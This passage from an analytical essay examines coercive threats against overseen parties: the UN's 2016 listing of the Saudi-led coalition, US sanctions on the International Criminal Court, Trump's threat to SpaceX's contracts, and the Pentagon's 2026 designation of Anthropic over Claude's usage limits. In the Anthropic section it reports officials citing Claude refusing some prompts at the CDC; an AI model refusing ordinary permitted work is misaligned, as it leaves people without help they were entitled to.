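The UN later reversed the removal. In August 2016 Ban told the Security Council that the coalition had sent him information about its measures to protect children, and he advised governments that wanted to protect their image to "protect children", as The Wire reported. His successor, António Guterres, put the coalition back on the list in October 2017, in a new section for parties that had taken steps to protect children. He removed the coalition in June 2020, citing a sustained fall in the number of children its air strikes killed and injured. The new section let the UN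 repeat the accusation with a milder punishment, which gave the coalition less reason to retaliate. It is unclear whether Guterres chose it for that purpose.

### Why the United States sanctioned a court it never joined

The ICC tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. It opened in 2002 under a treaty called the Rome Statute and has 125 member states. The court can try members' nationals for crimes committed anywhere. It can also try anyone, including nationals of non-members, for crimes committed on a member's territory.

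The United States objects to that second power, arguing that the court should have jurisdiction only over nationals of member states. President Clinton signed the Rome Statute in 2000, but President George W. Bush renounced the signature. Afghanistan and Palestine are members, so the court can investigate American soldiers for what they did in Afghanistan and Israeli leaders for what they did in Gaza. During Donald Trump's first term, the United States sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda. In November 2024 ICC judges issued warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. Trump signed a new sanctions order on 6 February 2025, soon after he returned to office.

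| Date | Whom the United States sanctioned |
| --- | --- |
| February 2025 | Karim Khan, then the chief prosecutor |
| June 2025 | Four judges |
| August 2025 | Two more judges and both deputy prosecutors |
| December 2025 | Two more judges |
| August 2026 | The court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a prosecution lawyer |
| 9 October 2026 | The court itself |

The dates up to 2025 come from JusticeInfo's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, and those of August 2026 from ABC News' *ICC slams US decision to sanction court's president, prosecution lawyer* (2026). Before 9 October, the State Department counted 17 sanctioned "persons", probably these 13 officials plus the UN human rights expert and the three Palestinian organisations that the United States had also sanctioned.

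An American company or citizen who provides services to a sanctioned person risks a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The sanctions therefore work through the court's suppliers, and the US government does not have to cut off any services itself. Netanyahu and Gallant control nothing that the court needs, but their ally, the United States, has power over its suppliers. A target can have a credible counter-threat without holding anything its overseer needs, if a more powerful state is willing to make the threat for it.

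### What the court could lose

When Herman von Hebel became the court's chief administrator in 2013, its discussions of computer systems were about efficiency. He told JusticeInfo that nobody worried about suppliers' nationality, while member states insisted on "zero growth" in the budget. The court's dependence on American companies grew through ordinary purchasing decisions.

The court's evidence systems were its most serious exposure. In 2022 the prosecutor's office began rebuilding them under the name Project Harmony, with help from Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture, and Avanade, a company the two had founded together. The court signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract for RelativityOne, an American platform for storing and reviewing evidence, and spent $1.2 million on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. It also opened an online portal, OTPLink, for witnesses and organisations to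 send in material. Between October 2023 and October 2024 the portal received 74,803 submissions containing 401,488 files.

Shortly before the sanctions, court staff said that they kept essentially all their evidence in the cloud and that losing Azure would paralyse investigations. Thorne, in *Artificial Sanctions*, written just after Trump's order, expected a less sudden effect. He thought investigators already had plenty of material to work on and could download more as a precaution, but that losing the software that sorts it would slow them down considerably. Reuters later reported that the court was backing up evidence in case Microsoft had to stop providing its services.

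Banking problems affected everyone at the court. The Globe Post (2025) mentioned reports in February 2025 that the court had paid staff in advance because it feared trouble with its banks. Khan's banks closed his accounts, and other sanctioned officials lost access to basic financial services. Under the court-wide sanctions, the ICC stands to lose the use of US dollars.

Uncertainty about the rules added to these losses. Terms such as "material support" are broad, and a company that misjudges them faces criminal penalties, so it may stop serving the court even when the law doesn't require it. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *The US lawfare against the international justice system* (2026) argues that a domestic American law has this effect abroad because American banks and technology companies have worldwide reach.

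### The prosecutor's email account

In May 2025 AP reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. A later AP article, carried by AM 920 The Answer as *Cut off by their banks and even iced out by Alexa*, states that Microsoft cancelled his address. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped the account and told reporters that its actions "did not in any way involve the cessation of services to the ICC".

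Smith's words do not fully contradict AP's account, because Microsoft could have disconnected Khan, who was under sanctions, and continued to serve the rest of the court. Who disconnected Khan, and on whose instructions, remains disputed, but Microsoft did not cut off the court itself in 2025. A Microsoft spokesperson said in October 2025 that nothing prevented the company from continuing to serve the ICC.

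The dispute mattered less for the court's planning than for Microsoft's reputation. American law already prohibited American companies from serving Khan, and the US government could extend the prohibition to the whole court at any time, as it did 17 months after the AP report. Court officials had to prepare for that extension whether or not Smith was right.

### The move to openDesk

On 31 October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. heise's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft* put the number of workstations at about 1,800. The switch lowers *H*, the value of the exposed assets.

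The court was still using Microsoft products some months later, and Thorne told JusticeInfo it was unclear how far the change had gone. CNews' *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026) relays a September 2026 account by the Russian news agency TASS of the court's draft budget for 2027. The draft set aside more than €1 million to keep information systems running, partly by moving them to suppliers outside US jurisdiction, and another €140,000 for consultants. Member states had also allowed the court to draw on a €10 million contingency fund. These plans suggest that much of the work remained.

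Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions*, citing a JusticeInfo report, says the court had replaced Microsoft's products with open-source software by 30 November 2026. That probably means the office programs, since openDesk handles documents, email and collaboration but not the work done in RelativityOne or the evidence portal. Court officials told Asem (2025) that they were keeping their protective measures confidential to keep them effective, so outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence has left American servers.

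Aliyeva, in *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC*, reports a claim by defence lawyer Gert-Jan Alexander Knops that Microsoft had itself ended its dealings with the court before the court-wide sanctions. She got the claim from TASS, and it is unconfirmed. American law did not require Microsoft to stop working with the court even after 9 October, because the US Treasury licensed certain cloud and software services that day.

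Buying from European suppliers does not remove the court's exposure to American sanctions either. In September 2026, before Washington had sanctioned the court as an institution, the Dutch cloud and secure email provider ProcoliX dropped its contracts with the court, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026). A European supplier may itself need American customers, banks or components. The European Union has a "blocking statute" that could forbid European companies from complying with the sanctions, but Knops doubted that it would eliminate the risk for them.

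### Disrupted work, unchanged warrants

The sanctions have slowed the court. The prosecutor's office lost time in the first few months trying to work out what its American staff and suppliers could lawfully do, and managers reportedly shut some staff out of whole case files. A project to provide medical care to victims fell more than a year behind because a partner organisation pulled out, according to AP's *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting*. The annual meeting of member states moved from New York to The Hague because sanctioned officials might not have been able to attend in the United States.

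The court has not withdrawn its threat. Israel asked it to withdraw the warrants while it considered Israel's challenge to its jurisdiction. In July 2025, a month after the first sanctions on judges, the court refused. Netanyahu and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, were still wanted on 30 November 2026, according to Arab News' *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*. That day the court opened its largest trial so far, of the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte. In early 2026, Thorne judged that the sanctions had made investigations harder but had not stopped them.

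The court has kept its existing warrants, but fear of sanctions may still have discouraged prosecutors from seeking new ones. They often apply for warrants in secret, so a delayed or abandoned application would leave no public trace.

The warrants have also had limited effect on the people they name. Netanyahu has good reason to expect the court to keep seeking his arrest, but less reason to expect to be arrested, because the court has no police and depends on states to make arrests. Fewer than half of the people it has sought since 2002 have appeared before it for trial, according to The New Arab's *Netherlands reportedly working with US to strip ICC of key powers*.

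### Whether legal duty made the court harder to move

The Rome Statute gives the court's prosecutor more freedom than it gives the judges. The prosecutor decides which crimes and suspects to pursue first. The judges must issue a warrant if they find reasonable grounds to believe that a person committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction and that an arrest appears necessary. The warrant then stays in force until they order otherwise.

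A duty like this is stricter than a leader's public pledge. A leader can still weigh the embarrassment of breaking a pledge (*R*) against the expected loss from keeping it (*qH*). A judge who follows the statute ignores *qH*, because a court's loss of its email or its bank is not a legal ground for cancelling a warrant. Ban had no such rule. He was responsible for both the list and the programmes that would lose money because of it, so it would have been strange for him to ignore those losses.

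If legal duty makes an overseer harder to pressure, the people with the most discretion should have given in first. Events since 2025 broadly fit this. The judges have kept their warrants in place, while some suppliers and partner organisations, which had no duty to stay, have left. In the past year seven countries have announced that they are leaving the court, and one of them, Chad, cited the United States in its decision. But suppliers and governments also care about different things from judges, so the pattern is only weak evidence that legal duty explains why the judges held out.

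The court's earlier dealings with the United States over Afghanistan are less encouraging. In April 2019, about a week after Washington revoked Bensouda's visa, a panel of ICC judges refused to let her open an investigation in Afghanistan. They ruled that it would not serve "the interests of justice", partly because they expected little cooperation from the governments concerned. Appeal judges overturned the decision in March 2020. In September 2021 her successor, Khan, said he would concentrate on crimes by the Taliban and the local branch of Islamic State and give lower priority to other allegations, including those against Americans. He cited limited resources. President Biden had already lifted the first round of sanctions by then.

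American pressure may not have influenced either decision, but both show how much discretion a legal duty can leave. The judges in 2019 had to interpret a vague phrase and the prosecutor had to set priorities, whereas the judges who dealt with Netanyahu's warrant were applying a more definite test. Legal duty should therefore protect an existing warrant better than it protects a possible investigation.

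Washington also tried to pressure the judges personally. The sanctions bar them and their families from the United States, and Courthouse News' *Sanctions and survival* (2025) describes judges losing their accounts. The judges serve a single nine-year term, which may have helped them resist because they cannot lose a reappointment by offending a government. But Ban was in the last seven months of his final term and faced no re-election either, so this cannot explain the contrast with him.

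### Other differences between the two cases

| | The UN list in 2016 | The ICC's warrants since 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decided | One official | Judges, on a prosecutor's application |
| Exposed asset | Money for aid programmes | Software, stored evidence and banking |
| Time to prepare | Four days between publication and removal | 20 months between the first sanctions and those on the whole court |
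| What the other side wanted | One name off a list | Exemption for nationals of all non-member states |

Time is probably the most important of these. Ban could not have found another source of several hundred million dollars in four days. The ICC had expected sanctions since Trump's election, and Reuters had reported in September 2025 that he was considering sanctions on the whole court. That gave officials a year to copy evidence, change software and pay part of the 2026 salaries early. Japan, the largest contributor, also paid its annual contribution early. The court may have held out partly because its supporters helped it lower *H*.

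The United States has also asked for much more than Saudi Arabia did. Ban could remove one name from the report and keep its findings. If the court gave up jurisdiction over nationals of non-member states, it would lose the cases against Netanyahu and Putin and any future case like them. The court therefore has more reason to refuse, because conceding would give up much of what it is trying to protect.

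American officials have also weakened any assurance that compliance would end the punishment. In 2026 the Trump administration announced a campaign to "systematically disable the ICC’s ability to operate" (quoted in Just Security's *What does the Trump Administration Statement on Dismantling the ICC Really Mean?*). Judges who took that literally would not expect cancelling a warrant to protect them. On 9 October Secretary of State Marco Rubio stated the threat more conditionally: "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC" (JNS's *US sanctions entire International Criminal Court in The Hague*).

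Above all, the court has not yet felt the full effect of the sanctions of 9 October, because they came with a licence that lets it continue most routine business. Libnanews' *CPI* explains that the licence covers salaries, rent, insurance and contributions from member states until 7 April 2027. Ban gave way because he expected a large and quick loss, whereas the court's judges have so far faced smaller losses and the prospect of a much larger one.

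### The ultimatum to the member states

The October licence is aimed at governments. A State Department fact sheet, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *International Criminal Court Sanctions* (2026), describes the 180 days as time for member states to show "meaningful progress" on American concerns, and warns that Washington can adjust the licence depending on the results. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) calls this an ultimatum. Since the judges would not withdraw the warrants, the United States turned to the member states, which can change the law the judges apply.

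Those people have plenty of discretion, and they disagree. Eight governments, including France, Germany, Japan and Britain, issued a joint statement supporting the court. The 21-member Bureau that runs the member states' assembly called on the United States to revoke the sanctions immediately, according to the ICC's *The Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties regrets sanctions*. Yet talking points circulated among diplomats before the November meeting included restricting the court's jurisdiction and ending its power to prosecute sitting heads of state. The New Arab relays a claim from anonymous sources that the Netherlands was working with Washington on such limits. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, said only that his government was in contact with many countries about possible proposals.

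Diplomats told Reuters that no concrete plan existed to amend the Rome Statute and that members were unlikely to grant blanket immunity to nationals of non-member states. They saw more room to "clarify" when the court can act. One idea was to exempt soldiers on international missions, which would address part of the American complaint but wouldn't help Netanyahu. A broader change could free him from the warrant even if no judge yielded to pressure.

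The amendment procedure makes it hard for the member states to comply even if they want to. Two thirds of them must approve a change, and then enough of them must ratify it. JusticeInfo estimates that a vote could come in December 2027 at the earliest, eight months after the licence expires. The members would therefore have to hope that the United States accepts a promise of an amendment. If Washington insists on a finished one by April, the same rigid procedure that has protected the warrants will prevent them from getting the court more time. They are also looking for other banks, and one option is for the European Central Bank to handle the court's money. Diplomats want a solution by mid-February, seven weeks before the licence expires.

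## US threats against suppliers it relied on: SpaceX in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026

The US government could threaten the ICC's access to American software because American companies have to obey US sanctions. The government also buys from American companies, and for some services it has few other suppliers. In June 2025 President Trump threatened to cancel the contracts of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and officials then found that the government needed most of them. In February 2026 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, threatened the AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude it was using for classified work. The department carried out its threat and took just over seven months to stop using Claude. At the end of November 2026 Anthropic had still not accepted the department's terms.

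In both disputes, the government was a customer quarrelling with a supplier, though it had national-security powers that ordinary customers lack. It fits the definition of an overseer because it wanted to change each company's conduct and could punish the company. It was not a neutral supervisor, however, because Trump was angry about Musk's criticism of him and the department wanted better contract terms for itself.

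### Musk's threat to retire Dragon

Musk left his government post at the end of May 2025 and began attacking President Trump's tax and spending bill. On 5 June Trump posted that the easiest way to save billions was to "terminate Elon's Governmental Subsidies and Contracts". Musk replied that SpaceX would immediately begin decommissioning Dragon, the capsule that carries NASA's astronauts. Within hours, a user on X advised both men to cool off, and Musk agreed to keep Dragon flying.

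Dragon was the only American craft that could carry people to and from the International Space Station. NASA had paid Boeing to develop a second, Starliner, but Starliner's thrusters failed on its first crewed flight in 2024 and NASA brought it home empty. Its two astronauts returned on a Dragon in March 2025. Without Dragon, NASA would have had to ask Russia for seats on its Soyuz capsules.

Reuters put SpaceX's government contracts at about $22 billion in total. The largest publicly known ones, with values from official announcements and press reports, included these:

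| Work | Approximate value | Alternatives in mid-2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flying crews to the space station | $5 billion | No American craft |
| 28 military launches | $5.9 billion | One certified rival, with a full order book of its own |
| A lander for NASA's return to the Moon | $4 billion | Blue Origin was building one for a later mission |
| Spy satellites | $1.8 billion | Not publicly known |
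| A craft to bring down the space station when it retires | Up to $843 million | No other company under contract |

The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that, within days of Trump's post, an official at the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, had asked the Defense Department and other agencies to list their SpaceX contracts. Officials concluded that they could not cancel most of them, because the Defense Department and NASA needed the work. The newspaper described the review as a search for waste, but Reuters' sources had said in June that it was also meant to prepare possible retaliation against Musk. On 24 July Trump wrote that he wanted Musk's companies to thrive.

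Cancelling the crew contract would have deprived NASA of its flights even if Musk had never replied, so that loss belongs in *C*, the direct cost of acting. Musk's reply added the risk that SpaceX would withdraw Dragon after any cancellation, even of a contract the government could easily do without. That risk belongs in *qH*. The Journal's account suggests that *C* was enough to stop most cancellations.

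Musk's counter-threat was also hard to believe for long. Retiring Dragon would have cost SpaceX the rest of a $5 billion contract, invited a lawsuit from NASA, and shown every other customer that Musk might cut them off in a temper. The counter-threat lasted only hours, but it gave the government a reason to reduce its dependence on him. The Washington Post reported that in the next few days NASA and Pentagon officials urged SpaceX's rivals to develop alternatives faster.

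Trump's threat had other weaknesses. He set no deadline and did not say what Musk had to do to keep the contracts, so Musk could not have complied. Trump could also back down easily, because he had only suggested a way of saving money. The government's exposure to SpaceX may therefore not be the only reason the threat lapsed. The government could have punished Musk more mildly by moving a few launches to a competitor, but it apparently did not.

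### Claude on classified networks

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is much better documented, because it went to court. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out facts neither side disputed, although the judge who wrote it ruled for Anthropic on most points.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the defence department used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC article reprinted by MyJoyOnline, Anthropic was the first advanced AI company whose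 tools were used by agencies doing classified work. Claude was also built into Maven Smart System, the department's main platform for organising intelligence, which the software company Palantir runs.

Anthropic's terms of use for the military already allowed more than its commercial terms, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on another of its platforms, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to drop its remaining restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons would select and attack people without a human decision.

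For three months Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft clauses. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The order raised *R*, the cost of backing down, because an exception for Anthropic would have undercut it and encouraged other suppliers to ask for exceptions.

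### The deadline of 27 February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with it, or any other federal agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct companies to supply the government, and force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

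Unlike Trump's threat to SpaceX, this one had all that Schelling thought a compellent threat needed: a demand, a deadline and a stated punishment. The California court later observed that using the Defense Production Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, whereas the designation treated it as a danger. The two measures make more sense together as bargaining, because both would have hurt Anthropic. But threatening to force the company to keep supplying Claude also showed how much the department wanted the model, which made the threat of a complete ban slightly less credible.

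Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. He had already offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. In his statement, he also offered to keep Claude available for as long as the move required.

At 3.47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred any company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the military used Claude in the campaign, according to the BBC's sources.

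The government had designed the punishment to affect Anthropic immediately but not the armed forces. Civilian agencies such as the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services began cutting off Claude within days, and contractors began looking for replacements, but the military, which depended on Claude most, kept it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out in court that the department was contradicting itself by requiring the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it.

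Negotiations also continued. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here", but they did not reach an agreement.

### The case for each side

The government mainly argues that elected leaders and their commanders, rather than a supplier, should decide which lawful military operations to carry out. In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to phone the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. Officials also cited an Anthropic executive who questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, and Claude's refusal to answer some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A refusal that wastes time in an office could get people killed in combat.

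Michael repeated the argument on television on 20 November 2026, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic's terms barred weapons development and "battlefield management applications". That list is longer than the one in the California ruling, which found that Anthropic had narrowed its demands to the two limits before the deadline.

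Anthropic answered that it was describing what its product could safely do, and that the department could buy from someone else. The limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not read the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The CDC had been using the commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the department before the deadline that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation its executive had asked about.

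Replacing Anthropic is therefore much easier to justify than punishing it. A customer may reasonably refuse to buy a tool with conditions attached. Both Amodei and the California judge accepted that the department could change suppliers, but not that it could also tell unrelated civilian agencies to drop Claude or order defence contractors to end all business with the company.

### Two laws and two rulings

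Hegseth made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge it in two different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March the California court temporarily blocked the designation under the older law, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's wider ban on contractors. On 8 April the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war.

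The California court gave its final ruling on 27 August and the D.C. Circuit on 25 September. The courts disagreed about why the government had acted, but much of the difference between their rulings comes from the wording of the two laws.

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
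| Does the law require a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Failure to hear Anthropic first | Unconstitutional | Harmless error |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation stands |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The department's written case for the designation was a four-page memorandum in which Michael complained that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" through the press. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left a lack of trust as its only argument against Anthropic in particular. Lin also thought a real fear of sabotage was inconsistent with Michael's friendly email of 4 March and with the government's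 later talks with Anthropic about Mythos, a newer model that is good at finding security flaws in software.

The D.C. Circuit's majority found "ample support" for the department's decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour, according to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). They relied on Claude's refusals at one agency and on evidence that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. They did not reject Lin's reading of the older law. FASCSA covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system, and the majority thought a company could do this without meaning harm.

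The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude Gov after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Lin had found that each new version replaced the old one only after the department had tested and approved it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA also required malice. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

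The majority's reasoning could apply to many other companies, because every AI developer trains its own models and every current model is somewhat unpredictable. Anthropic made this objection on 13 October, when it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of wide importance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the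 executive since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November, and neither side had announced a settlement.

For now, the wider bans are void, and a permanent injunction in California protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and its unrelated business with defence contractors. The narrower ban still stands, so the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work that contractors do for it. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* advises contractors that they have to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

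### Seven months to replace one supplier

The department had substitutes for Claude but needed time to install them. It signed contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI, a company Musk founded. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by 11 September officials were fast-tracking the move and had begun introducing frontier models tuned for military use. On 5 October a spokesperson announced that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

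Sources give different deadlines for the move. Six months from Hegseth's announcement was 27 August, a memorandum of 5 March gave the department's offices 180 days, until 1 September, and Mondaq gives 30 September. The department therefore finished between a few days and more than five weeks late. The BBC's sources said staff were still using Claude in the week before the announcement, for research, intelligence work and operations against Iran. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such tools "are not just plug and play", and that removing them can be painful once an organisation has built them into its systems.

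The announcement may also have claimed more than was true. On 20 November a television interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He answered that it was not using it for "war activities", supply-chain work, or the tasks that Anthropic refused, which did not rule out other uses. The government had been discussing Mythos with Anthropic since April, and press reports that month said that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using it. In May Michael had called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the government as a whole was handling.

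### How a phase-out makes a threat easier to carry out

Invented numbers can show how a phase-out changes the inequality. Suppose a government loses 2 for every month it goes without a supplier's service, and a replacement takes six months to install. Punishing the supplier is worth 6 to the government (*V*), and it would lose 3 by backing down (*R*). With an immediate ban it loses 12, which is more than *V* + *R* = 9, so the supplier can ignore the threat.

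Now suppose the government gives itself six months to replace the supplier. If the supplier keeps working until the replacement is ready, the government loses only what the move takes, say 2 (*C*). If the supplier walks out on the first day, the government loses another 12 (*H*). The government will therefore act only if 9 is greater than 2 + 12*q*, which means *q* must be below about 0.58. *H* shrinks as the work moves over. With two months left, *H* is 4, and the government would act even if it were certain that the supplier would walk out.

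The phase-out therefore turns a certain loss into a risk, whose size depends on the supplier. Three things kept the risk low in Anthropic's case. The company had offered to help with the move. It could not switch off models it had already delivered, although it could have refused to provide new ones. Trump had also threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not cooperate during the six months, an example of lowering *q* by threatening a separate penalty for retaliation.

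Anthropic gave up the kind of counter-threat that Musk had made when it promised an orderly handover. It may have had little choice. The department argued that the company might disable its technology in the middle of a war, and a threat to withdraw Claude during the fighting in Iran would have been the best evidence for that charge. Nobody had accused SpaceX of being an unreliable supplier before Musk himself raised the possibility of withdrawing its services. Lin cited Anthropic's offer to help with a transition as a sign that the private talks had been respectful.

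The same six-month phase-out would not have worked against SpaceX. If the replacement in the example took two years, the government would have no service for 18 months after the phase-out ended, and would lose 36. Boeing had been working on Starliner for more than a decade. NASA could not expect another company to build a capsule, test it and prove it safe for astronauts within a few months.

A phase-out also has drawbacks for the overseer. It shows the target how much the overseer still needs the service, and it gives the target time to find other customers and go to court, where Anthropic won its first injunction within a month. The overseer also has to trust a supplier it has just accused of being dangerous. Lin treated some of the government's continued dealings with Anthropic as evidence against the government, so a phase-out can weaken the legal case for the punishment while making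 it easier for the overseer to bear.

Replacement suppliers work better if the overseer prepares them before it makes a threat. The department had given Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements like Anthropic's in July 2025, but its classified systems already relied on Claude. Anthropic's clearance had taken 18 months, three times as long as the phase-out. If the department had prepared a second model for classified work in 2025, it might have been able to drop Claude within weeks. But keeping several suppliers ready costs money every year, and it protects the overseer only if they do not all insist on the same limits.

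### Why one company was punished and the other was not

| | SpaceX, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Substitutes | None for crew flights, few for much of the rest | Several competing AI models |
| Time needed to switch | Years | About seven months |
| Supplier's counter-threat | Retire Dragon, withdrawn within hours | None; offered to help with the move |
| The government's demand | None stated | Accept "all lawful uses" by a fixed time |
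| Cost of backing down | Low | Raised by a written policy and a public deadline |

Substitutes and time probably explain most of the difference between the two cases. Officials reviewing SpaceX's contracts reportedly said most were kept because the government needed them. Hegseth cited other vendors as a reason not to give way to Anthropic. The two counter-threats matter less, since Musk withdrew his almost immediately and the review still found most of the contracts indispensable.

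But all the differences in the table point the same way, so two cases cannot show how much each one mattered. Politics may also have played a part. Musk had been one of Trump's largest donors and later made up with him, whereas Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". If the president had stayed angry with Musk, officials might have found SpaceX's contracts easier to cancel. The administration was also not united on Anthropic. In September a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the ban after remarks by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

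### A punishment that did not change Anthropic's terms

Anthropic seems to have taken the threat seriously. Before Hegseth set a deadline, Amodei offered to help the department leave, so he apparently thought the company might lose its military work, even if he did not foresee the wider bans. The threat was therefore at least partly credible but not effective, because Anthropic kept both limits.

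The department's demands are part of the explanation. Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions in ordinary negotiations, before anyone mentioned a designation. The two that remained were the ones it cared about most, and it told the department that dropping them "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The ultimatum therefore applied to the demands Anthropic was least likely to accept. Fearon makes a similar point about crises, where a defender mostly ends up threatening challengers who have already decided to take the risk.

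The punishment was also lighter than it first looked. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of bans could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about them. The March injunction then removed the widest bans, but Anthropic still lost military work, including an agreement worth at most $200 million over two years. In November the company raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Anthropic still claims the exclusion lost it billions in business, but no court has tested that figure.

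Anthropic may also have doubted that conceding would protect it, although Hegseth had offered a clear deal in February. Months later, the government argued in court that the company could secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said. Lin took this as an admission that accepting the department's terms on 27 February would not have spared Anthropic the designation. The argument came too late to have influenced Anthropic's decision in February, but it makes it harder for Anthropic to settle now, because a company has less to gain from changing a clause if the government distrusts it on principle.

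The department got part of what it wanted, since it now has other suppliers it considers acceptable and no longer depends on a single model for classified work. Lin thought the punishment was also meant as an example to others, and trade associations told her their members feared similar treatment. Yet OpenAI says its own contracts with the department rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" (Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Those limits seem similar to the ones Anthropic lost its military business over, though they may differ in who decides whether a particular use breaks them, the question Hegseth and Michael kept returning to. If OpenAI's limits are as strict as they seem, the department spent seven months replacing Anthropic without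 getting rid of the restrictions.

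## A US export rule and China's rare earths, 2025–2026

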